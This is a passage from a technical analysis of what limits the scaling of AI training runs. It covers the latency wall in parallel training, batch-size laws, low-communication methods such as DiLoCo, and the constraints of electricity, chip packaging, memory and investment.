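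The direct measurements stop at 7 billion parameters, but model size seems to matter little, so the larger gap in the evidence is the amount of training text. A batch of about 20 million tokens looks safe for a run on 10 trillion tokens. At about 110 million, the same formula implies that the run would need twice the minimum amount of text, which few developers would accept unless they were in a great hurry. Batches of a billion tokens would need a better optimiser or some other change in how models learn, and no published experiment on language models comes close to that size.

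## The shortest time a training step can take

Every gradient step passes the batch forward through all the model's layers and then back. Each layer takes a minimum amount of time, because a chip needs a few microseconds to start a multiplication and a few more to exchange the result with other chips. Adding chips doesn't shorten these delays. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to estimate how large a training run could get before these delays, or the amount of data to move, limited it.

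### What the simulator calculates

The simulator starts with an amount of training compute. It calculates the size of the model by assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, and takes the number of layers and the batch size from past trends. It then searches the ways of dividing the work by data, matrix slices, layers and experts, and estimates how long a gradient step would take with each. For a single multiplication, it takes the time for the arithmetic or for moving data within the chip, whichever is longer, and adds a fixed startup delay. Finally, it looks for the smallest cluster that can finish the run in three months.

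The hardware speeds come from data sheets for eight-GPU servers, with clock rates lowered to match tests under sustained load. The simulator ignores chip failures, uneven routing to experts and the calculation of attention scores. All of these slow real runs, so its results are optimistic for the hardware and methods it covers.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say efficient scaling ends when utilisation falls below 80% of what one GPU can sustain alone. The table shows where that happens, in FLOP.

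| Chip | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |

The H100 reaches its limit slightly earlier than the A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than the speed of its memory and network links. On all three chips, no training run larger than about 2 × 10^31 FLOP can finish in three months at any level of efficiency.

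### Why efficiency falls near 10^28 FLOP

A short calculation comes close to the simulated result for the H100. A server with eight of these chips does about 4 × 10^15 multiply-adds per second and can receive about 2 × 10^11 16-bit numbers per second from other servers. Suppose it holds a square slice of each matrix, *w* numbers wide, and works on *n* tokens at a time. Each layer then needs 6*w*²*n* multiply-adds in the two passes combined, and the exchanges bring in 8*wn* numbers. Arithmetic and communication take equally long when

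6*w*²*n* / (4 × 10^15) = 8*wn* / (2 × 10^11), so *w* ≈ 27,000

With a narrower slice, the server waits for the network. It also has to process at least about 600 tokens at a time, or it will spend longer reading and writing gradients in memory than multiplying.

These two minimums limit how many servers can share a model. With 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, a model with 13 trillion parameters can keep about 300,000 servers, or 2.5 million H100s, busy. Training it would take three months and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A model twice as large could keep twice as many servers busy, but it needs four times the arithmetic, so training would take six months. To finish in three months, a developer would have to split the work into smaller pieces, which would leave the chips idle part of the time.

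Faster links between servers would postpone this. NVIDIA sold a version of its H100 cluster with 4.5 times the usual bandwidth between servers, which reduces the minimum slice width to about 5,900. The slices are then small enough to stay in on-chip memory. If bandwidth were the only limit, such a cluster could handle runs of about 10^34 FLOP, but latency would become the limit long before that.

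### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify each layer to two matrix multiplications, one after the other. When many chips share a matrix, they have to exchange results after each multiplication. The researchers found that even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, and they allow about as long for the exchange, which makes 9 microseconds in total. The signal has to go through two multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. (The backward pass also calculates the gradients of the weights, but the next layer doesn't have to wait for those.) This gives

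time per step ≥ 4 × layers × latency

For a model with 120 layers, the shortest possible step lasts 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can read at most 7.3 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that can finish training has about 370 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. As a formula,

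*N* ≤ (*t*_train × *B*) / (80 × layers × *t*_latency)

where *N* is the number of parameters, *B* the batch size in tokens, and 80 comes from multiplying the 4 delays per layer by the 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 120*N*², or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

A batch ten times larger would allow ten times as many parameters. The larger model would train on ten times as much text, so the wall would rise a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10^33 FLOP. Cutting the latency or the number of layers to a tenth would have the same effect. Because the estimate is so sensitive to these values, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust it only to within a factor of 10 to 100.

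If each training step took the minimum time, the chips would be idle most of the time. To keep them busy, a pipeline with one layer per stage needs about two microbatches per layer, and each microbatch involves six multiplications at every stage. The step then lasts at least 12 × layers × latency, three times the minimum. This reduces the size of the largest possible model to a third and its training compute to a ninth. With 100 layers, the paper puts the compute limit for efficient training at 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

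Multiplications in real training runs have taken much longer than these delays. In the training of Falcon-180B, a typical multiplication took about a millisecond on each A100, over a hundred times the 9 microseconds assumed here.

### Batches and layers that grow with the model

A model with hundreds of trillions of parameters is unlikely to be trained with GPT-3's batch size. In the simulator, the batch grows with the sixth root of training compute and reaches about 84 million tokens at the wall. If depth follows the trend of past models, such a model would have nearly 800 layers. The larger batch raises the limit, and the extra layers lower it. Epoch AI says that moving the wall past about 7 × 10^31 FLOP would require batches to grow faster than the sixth root of compute.

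They may well do so, judging by the batch-size laws from Zhang and colleagues and from DeepSeek. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, along with Epoch AI, reran the simulation with these laws for dense models on H100s. The last column gives the approximate batch size that each law implies at its own threshold.

| Batch grows with | Efficient scaling ends (FLOP) | Batch at that point (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
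| Compute^0.17, the baseline | 2 × 10^28 | 27 million |
| Tokens^0.47, Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 10^30 | 340 million |
| Compute^0.33, DeepSeek | 3 × 10^33 | at least 8 billion |

Small differences in the exponent matter so much because a larger batch allows a larger run, which in turn allows an even larger batch. With DeepSeek's law, the latency wall moves to about 3 × 10^36 FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the whole world uses in a year.

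The DeepSeek row is hard to believe, since it needs batches far larger than any in published tests. The middle row is more plausible, but it extrapolates from a fit on at most 25 billion training tokens to about 3 × 10^15 tokens. If the useful batch size instead levels off at 17 million tokens, as the tests on OLMo suggested, efficiency would start to fall at a little under 10^28 FLOP and the wall would be somewhere under 10^31 FLOP.

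### More text per parameter, and sparse models

The wall comes from a limit on how many tokens a model can process in three months. Developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same 7.3 × 10^15 tokens would suit a model with 37 trillion parameters, and the wall would fall tenfold, to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Training on fewer tokens per parameter would raise the wall, but Epoch AI rejects this option because it wastes compute.

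The number of tokens also looks unrealistic because it is about fifteen times the number on the entire indexed web, which Epoch AI estimates at 500 trillion in a separate analysis.

If a mixture-of-experts model divides its weights among *E* experts per layer and each token uses one, training takes 1/*E* as much arithmetic as for a dense model with the same number of parameters. It still takes as many steps, so the limit on the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, is *E* times lower. A model trained at that limit has as many parameters as a dense model at its own limit and is trained on as much text.

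Sparse models could do better if they tolerate larger batches. In their simulator, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch grows with the square root of *E*, which exactly cancels the loss at the wall, but they had no measurements to support this. They also didn't know whether a sparse model should be trained on 20 tokens per parameter or only 20 per parameter it uses, so their results for sparse models are less reliable than those for dense ones.

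### Latency in real networks

Nine microseconds is optimistic for an exchange that involves many servers. Epoch AI's separate analysis uses this formula for the time that one multiplication and exchange take, in microseconds:

7.4 + 2 × (0.6 × GPUs per server + 5 × log2(servers))

Here "GPUs per server" counts only the GPUs taking part in the exchange. The analysis considers a cluster that splits each matrix 2,000 ways. The matrix is sliced in both directions, so each exchange involves about 45 GPUs, spread over 16 servers, and takes about 50 microseconds. The analysis also counts four multiplications per layer instead of two, because a real layer includes attention. Each layer then adds 400 microseconds to every step, compared with 36 in the calculation above.

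This analysis nevertheless puts the limit at 7 × 10^30 FLOP, less than a factor of three below the previous estimate. It assumes nine months of training and batches of 60 million tokens, a figure rumoured for GPT-4, and these more generous assumptions offset most of the extra latency. If every exchange could stay inside one server, the limit would be about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

Both analyses use latencies from A100 and H100 systems. All 45 GPUs in an exchange would fit in one of NVIDIA's newer 72-GPU racks, but that alone might not make the exchange faster. If the same formula held for a rack, passing numbers along 45 GPUs in turn would take about 61 microseconds, slightly longer than the route through 16 servers. The rack would be faster only if the chips combined their numbers in fewer hops, which depends on software and switches. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that latency had improved more slowly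 since 2017 than any other important measure of hardware performance.

### Lower latency and faster links

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut, to 0.9 microseconds, is about the most that technology like today's could achieve. A GPU needs a good fraction of that time just to read from its own memory. Distance also matters, since light in a fibre travels only about 180 metres in 0.9 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s with several improvements.

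| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |

For dense models, lower latency alone raises the limit of efficient training 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but the two together raise it about 2,500-fold. If only one improves, the other soon becomes the bottleneck. The paper's conclusion says that better links could extend efficient training by a factor of at most 100, which is hard to reconcile with this table. Achieving both improvements would be demanding, though, because millions of chips would need links as fast, and latency as low, as those between chips in a single server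 today.

### Shallower models

Halving the number of layers would raise the latency wall fourfold, provided the model learned just as well. A developer could keep the number of parameters the same by making each layer wider, and wider matrices are also easier to split among chips.

Researchers know little about how much quality a model loses when it is trained with fewer layers. The simulator's depth trend comes from models that DeepMind trained for a 2022 study, which didn't test whether their proportions were the best ones. Epoch AI mentions experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of quality. But those layers may still have been necessary during training, so the experiments are weak evidence for training shallow models from the start. Epoch AI considers larger batches a more likely way past the wall.

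### Synchronising rarely

Copies of a model normally combine their gradients in every training step, and this can work even between distant data centres. Epoch AI considers an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop around the United States, where each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for 240 million exchanges, which would allow 6 × 10^31 FLOP of training with 60 million tokens per batch. Bandwidth limits training more than this delay does. Sending the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model through one large network switch takes about 5 seconds per step, which would limit the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers could raise this limit by installing more switches and fibres.

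A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting groups of chips train separately. Each group has its own copy of the model and takes, say, 100 steps on its own share of the text. The groups then average the changes in their weights since the round began. A second optimiser applies this average to the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and every group continues from the result. Synchronising once every 100 steps cuts the total traffic about a hundredfold.

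The groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so averaging their changes gives a poorer update than one computed jointly. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for less communication. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the effect on a small language model using perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

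| Groups | Every step | Every 128 steps | Every 512 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.1 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 36.0 |

Synchronising every 512 steps made the model worse in both cases. At 128 steps, the model was worse than with normal training in one case and better in the other, so the harm at that interval is probably too small for such a test to measure.

Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found almost no loss of quality at larger scale. The system divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one per step, so each fragment is synchronised every 24 steps and the traffic stays even. Groups continue training during the exchange. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in eight groups averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for normal training. Dense models with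 up to 9 billion parameters also matched normal training, though these were trained on much less text.

Because no group has to wait for the others, a broken chip stops only its own group. The DeepMind researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year. Eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a normal run that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. The simulated failure rate is about six times the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, so the advantage would be smaller at Meta's rate.

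Separate groups still need some coordination. In a test on two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds, the average score on image tests was 37.6 when the system waited for all eight groups before updating the shared model. The score fell to 25.7 when the system updated the model as soon as any one group sent its results. Adding a short wait, during which the chips kept working, brought the score back to 37.0.

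The largest run of this kind took place over the ordinary internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. They synchronised every 30 steps using a method called SparseLoCo, which sends only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 weights. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

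(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The messages are therefore 146 times smaller than a full set of 32-bit changes. Participants save what they haven't sent and add it to later rounds. In each round they trained for 20 minutes and exchanged data for 70 seconds, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet with a model of 10 billion parameters, the figure was 82.1%, although the run synchronised only every 100 steps.

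Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text in a normal cluster. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). The models used different training text, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much rare synchronisation harms a model. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes SparseLoCo, lists only 61.1% on MMLU for the 72-billion-parameter model, possibly because it was tested before a final phase of training on better text.

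The run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 40,000 times less than the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall. The run shows that slow links between groups are manageable, but the latency wall comes from delays inside each copy of the model, which DiLoCo doesn't change. Eight groups each taking steps on a million tokens get through the text no faster than one cluster with a batch of 8 million. DiLoCo would move the wall only if separate groups could make good use of more tokens at a time than a single large batch can. DeepMind's comparisons don't settle this, because the groups split up the copies of the model that a normal cluster would have had.

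### Serial time in reinforcement learning

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and a test or another model scores the result. The weight update then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. During an attempt, the model has to generate each token before it can start on the next. A developer can run thousands of attempts side by side, but an attempt that counts only if the final result works can't get a score until it is finished. If every update waits for new attempts,

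time per update ≥ tokens per attempt × time per token + time for tools and scoring

An A100 took 19 milliseconds per token to run Llama 3.1 8B in the timing tests described earlier. Splitting a model across more chips speeds up generation until latency sets the limit. In the 120-layer model above, each token passes forward through two multiplications per layer, so it takes at least 2 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds. The table applies these two speeds to attempts of three illustrative lengths and excludes the time for tools, scoring and the update itself.

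| Tokens per attempt | Time at 19 ms per token | Updates in three months | Time at 2.2 ms per token | Updates in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 minutes | 41,000 | 22 seconds | 365,000 |
| 128,000 | 41 minutes | 3,200 | 4.6 minutes | 29,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 hours | 415 | 36 minutes | 3,700 |

By comparison, the latency wall for ordinary training allowed 1.8 billion steps in the same three months. The times calculated at 19 milliseconds are underestimates for the longer attempts, because generation slows as the model's record of the conversation grows.

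Running tools can take longer than generating tokens. If each attempt includes an experiment that runs for a day, only about 90 updates can be made one after another in three months, however fast the chips are.

Whether this slows training depends on how many updates the model needs, and larger batches can reduce that number. Reinforcement learning may work with very large batches, as it did for the agent that played Dota 2. Developers can also avoid waiting by starting new attempts before the previous ones have finished. Updates then come more often, but they use attempts by an older version of the model, which may make mistakes that the current version no longer makes. Scoring intermediate steps gives earlier feedback on tasks where someone can tell whether a half-finished attempt is going well. In a long research project, partial progress may be almost as hard to judge as the final result.

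## Electricity and chip supply as earlier limits

A training run can reach the limits on parallel training only if the developer has enough chips, electricity and money. In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would take the largest run from about 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It judged this growth feasible and estimated how much compute each of four possible constraints would allow.

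| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | Companies build the giant sites they were planning |
| Power, many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | US data-centre capacity grows 10–30% a year |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | GPU production grows 30–100% a year |
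| Data | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | An image or a second of video is worth about 22 tokens |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Batches grow with the cube root of model size |

Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit and chip supply the second. Its estimate of the data limit was the least certain, because nobody knows how much a model can learn about language from video. That estimate also leaves out text written by AI models. If such text proves good enough to train on, a developer could generate as much as it wanted, but doing so would roughly double the computation.

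### Electricity

The central power estimate starts from about 40 GW of US data-centre capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, that becomes 90 GW by 2030. Other uses take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. If the largest company has a third of this and devotes 80% of its share to one run, the run gets

30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts. That is about 200 times the 27 megawatts used to train Llama 3.1 405B, for 5,000 times the computation. Epoch AI assumed that more efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 2, and a run three times as long by a factor of 3.

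Two of the 2024 analysis's inputs already look wrong, in opposite directions. AI data centres have grown faster than it expected. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. By that last date, the five leading developers together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. At OpenAI's ratio of 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, these would draw about 6.7 GW, roughly what the 2024 analysis implied for all AI data centres in North America combined. Some of this capacity may be outside North America, but Epoch AI also thinks that most AI computing takes place outside these five developers.

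The 80% share assumed for a single run, on the other hand, looks too high. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a final run got a quarter of the fleet, the 8 GW above would shrink to 2.5 GW. A developer could give one run more, but it would have to turn away customers or stop other research.

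OpenAI's power use can't keep tripling every year for long. At that rate, it would pass 30 GW in two and a half years, which is as much as Epoch AI had expected all AI in the United States to get by 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI reported that a new transmission line took about ten years, a grid connection about five, and a large transformer up to two. Developers can avoid some of these waits by generating power on site, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. The United States added 25 GW of gas plants a year in the 2000s, so expansion on this scale has happened before, though not for one industry.

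Money is a smaller obstacle to getting electricity, because a company that can afford the chips can usually afford a power plant to run them. A gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000.

### Chips, packaging and memory

In 2026, the companies closest to chip production described chips as a tighter limit than electricity. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he had asked cloud companies about electricity. They told him they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

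This is useful evidence, but it comes second-hand from customers who want TSMC to build more factories. Plans made in 2020 also can't have allowed for the demand that followed ChatGPT. TSMC has a strong reason to check its customers' claims, because it would be left with idle factories if its chips sat in storage. By July, Wei said, TSMC was tracking the buildings and racks at its customers' data centres to make sure they could use the chips it shipped.

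The worst shortage is in packaging, the step that joins GPU dies to their memory stacks. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei called its packaging capacity "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and welcomed a competing technology that could meet some of the demand. The company raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 10 to 20% for packaging, testing, masks and similar work. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company kept that budget and said demand for CoWoS, its main packaging process, was still strong.

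Packaging capacity is tight even though it has grown about as fast as Epoch AI assumed in its most optimistic case. TSMC was expected to reach 33,000 to 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2024. Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025) reports that analysts expect 120,000 to 130,000 a month by late 2026. If that is right, capacity will have grown by about 90% a year, compared with the 60% that TSMC had planned. The forecast is second-hand, and TSMC doesn't publish the figure.

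Memory is also in short supply. In April 2026, a Samsung executive said that the gap between supply and demand for AI memory would widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Memory prices support his forecast. Wei, whose company, TSMC, had a 68% gross margin, said he was jealous of a memory company's 86%. Such margins give memory makers a strong reason to expand, but new factories take years to build.

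Shortages of finished data centres also persist. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by 5 billion dollars because of late "third party capacity deliveries". The phrase could mean power, buildings or equipment.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest 720 to 740 billion dollars in 2026, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. Their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

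That is an enormous sum, but it would be only 37% more than in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by 49% a year then gives

1.37 × 1.49 ≈ 2.0

If chips take the same share of spending, these companies would buy about twice as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026. Rising memory prices could reduce that amount.

Leading developers have grown faster than this partly by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If that budget tripled twice more, it would reach $450 billion a year, over 60% of what the four companies together plan to invest in 2026. Epoch AI points out that once the top developers hold much of the world's compute, their growth will depend on how fast total production grows.

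The four companies could also run short of cash. Their combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell 70% from a year earlier, to 62 billion dollars, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. They can borrow, but the rating agency Moody's warned that such plans could "threaten credit quality", according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Investors could therefore slow the growth before a shortage of chips or electricity does.

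### What is known about recent training runs

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest run it knows of is still xAI's Grok 4 from mid-2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Larger training runs may well have taken place since, but developers seldom publish enough to tell. Epoch AI has had to infer the training compute of several models from their performance, using benchmark scores for language models. This method is weak for new models because better training techniques also raise scores.

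OpenAI's fleet gives a rough idea of how large a training run was possible. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips it had at the end of 2025 could do about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 implies a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-2026. That would have taken nearly all of the half of the fleet that OpenAI devotes to research. With 8-bit arithmetic, or with the chips added since the end of 2025, it would have taken perhaps a quarter of the fleet or less. The trend could therefore have continued into 2026, but no published figure confirms that it did.

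### When training would reach each threshold

Starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, the time to reach a larger run is

years = log(target / 5 × 10^26) / log(growth per year)

The table applies this to three targets: the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect H100 clusters to start losing efficiency, Epoch AI's figure for 2030, and the latency wall for a three-month run.

| Growth per year | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 2 × 10^31 FLOP |
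|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Late 2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 4 times | Early 2028 | Late 2029 | Early 2033 |
| 3 times | Late 2028 | Around the end of 2030 | Early 2035 |
| 2 times | Late 2030 | Early 2034 | Late 2040 |

If training runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training and says that growth could slow after 2027 if this trend ends. Removing a third of fivefold growth in logarithmic terms leaves 5^(2/3), or 2.9. The spending plans for 2027 suggest twofold growth, though a sudden drop to that pace in 2025 is unrealistic. If growth stayed fivefold until the end of 2027 and then fell to twofold, training would still pass 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2027, but it would not reach 2 × 10^31 until about 2037.

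The thresholds are uncertain, but the dates depend only weakly on them. If training compute grows fivefold a year, raising a threshold tenfold delays the date by only 1.4 years. The choice of batch-size law has a larger effect on when efficiency starts to fall. With the law from Zhang and colleagues, the first threshold rises to 3 × 10^30 FLOP, and the date moves from late 2027 to late 2030.

The dates also don't show whether anyone could power such runs. Suppose a developer trains for three months on NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs in 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation and with the whole site drawing 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would then draw about 0.9 GW, less than half the power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would draw 9 GW, above Epoch AI's range for a single campus.

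By the same calculation, a training run at the latency wall would need 900 GW and 360 million GPUs. The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023. Even if efficiency keeps improving by 28% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2024, such a run in early 2032 would need about 230 GW. Only chips close to the efficiency ceiling for conventional technology would reduce that to a few gigawatts. Fivefold growth until 2032 is therefore very hard to believe, and electricity and chip supply seem likely to limit training runs before latency does.

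### How one shortage affects the others

A developer short of electricity can do more computing with efficient chips, and the easiest way to make a chip efficient is to slow it down. As with stacked dies, two chips at half power do about 1.6 times the work of one at full power. But this takes twice as many chips, and TSMC is already short of packaging capacity. When chips are scarcer than electricity, it makes sense to run each one at higher power instead, which fits NVIDIA's decision to add 500 watts to Rubin.

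Slower progress in chips would also lead developers to use larger clusters. If training compute grows 40-fold, a run of the same length needs 20 times as many GPUs if each GPU is twice as fast, and 40 times as many if GPU speed doesn't improve.

Whether this makes the loss of efficiency arrive sooner depends on which part of the chip stops improving. In the earlier calculation for servers with eight H100s, a narrower matrix slice left the server waiting for its network, and too few tokens left it waiting for memory. Together, these two minimums imply that, for a given model and batch,

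greatest efficient speed of the cluster ∝ (network bandwidth)² × memory bandwidth / (arithmetic speed)²

If arithmetic, links and memory all double in speed, so does the cluster's greatest efficient speed. If none of them improves, a developer who keeps adding chips soon reaches that limit. If only arithmetic stalls, the limit still rises. Slower progress in transistors might therefore be less of a problem for parallel training than for the cost of computing, provided that engineers keep making the links faster.

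Scarce power also forces developers to spread a training run over several sites, each on a different part of the grid. Epoch AI expects that by 2030 developers could connect pairs of data centres at 4 to 20 petabits per second, using 8 to 32 switches per pair, each faster than today's. That would allow runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Fibre is cheap compared with the chips it connects, so linking distant sites should be easier than finding power for each one.

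A developer who can't get more chips or power can still train for longer. Doubling the length of a run halves the chips and power it needs and raises the latency wall fourfold, but the model may be out of date by the time it is finished.
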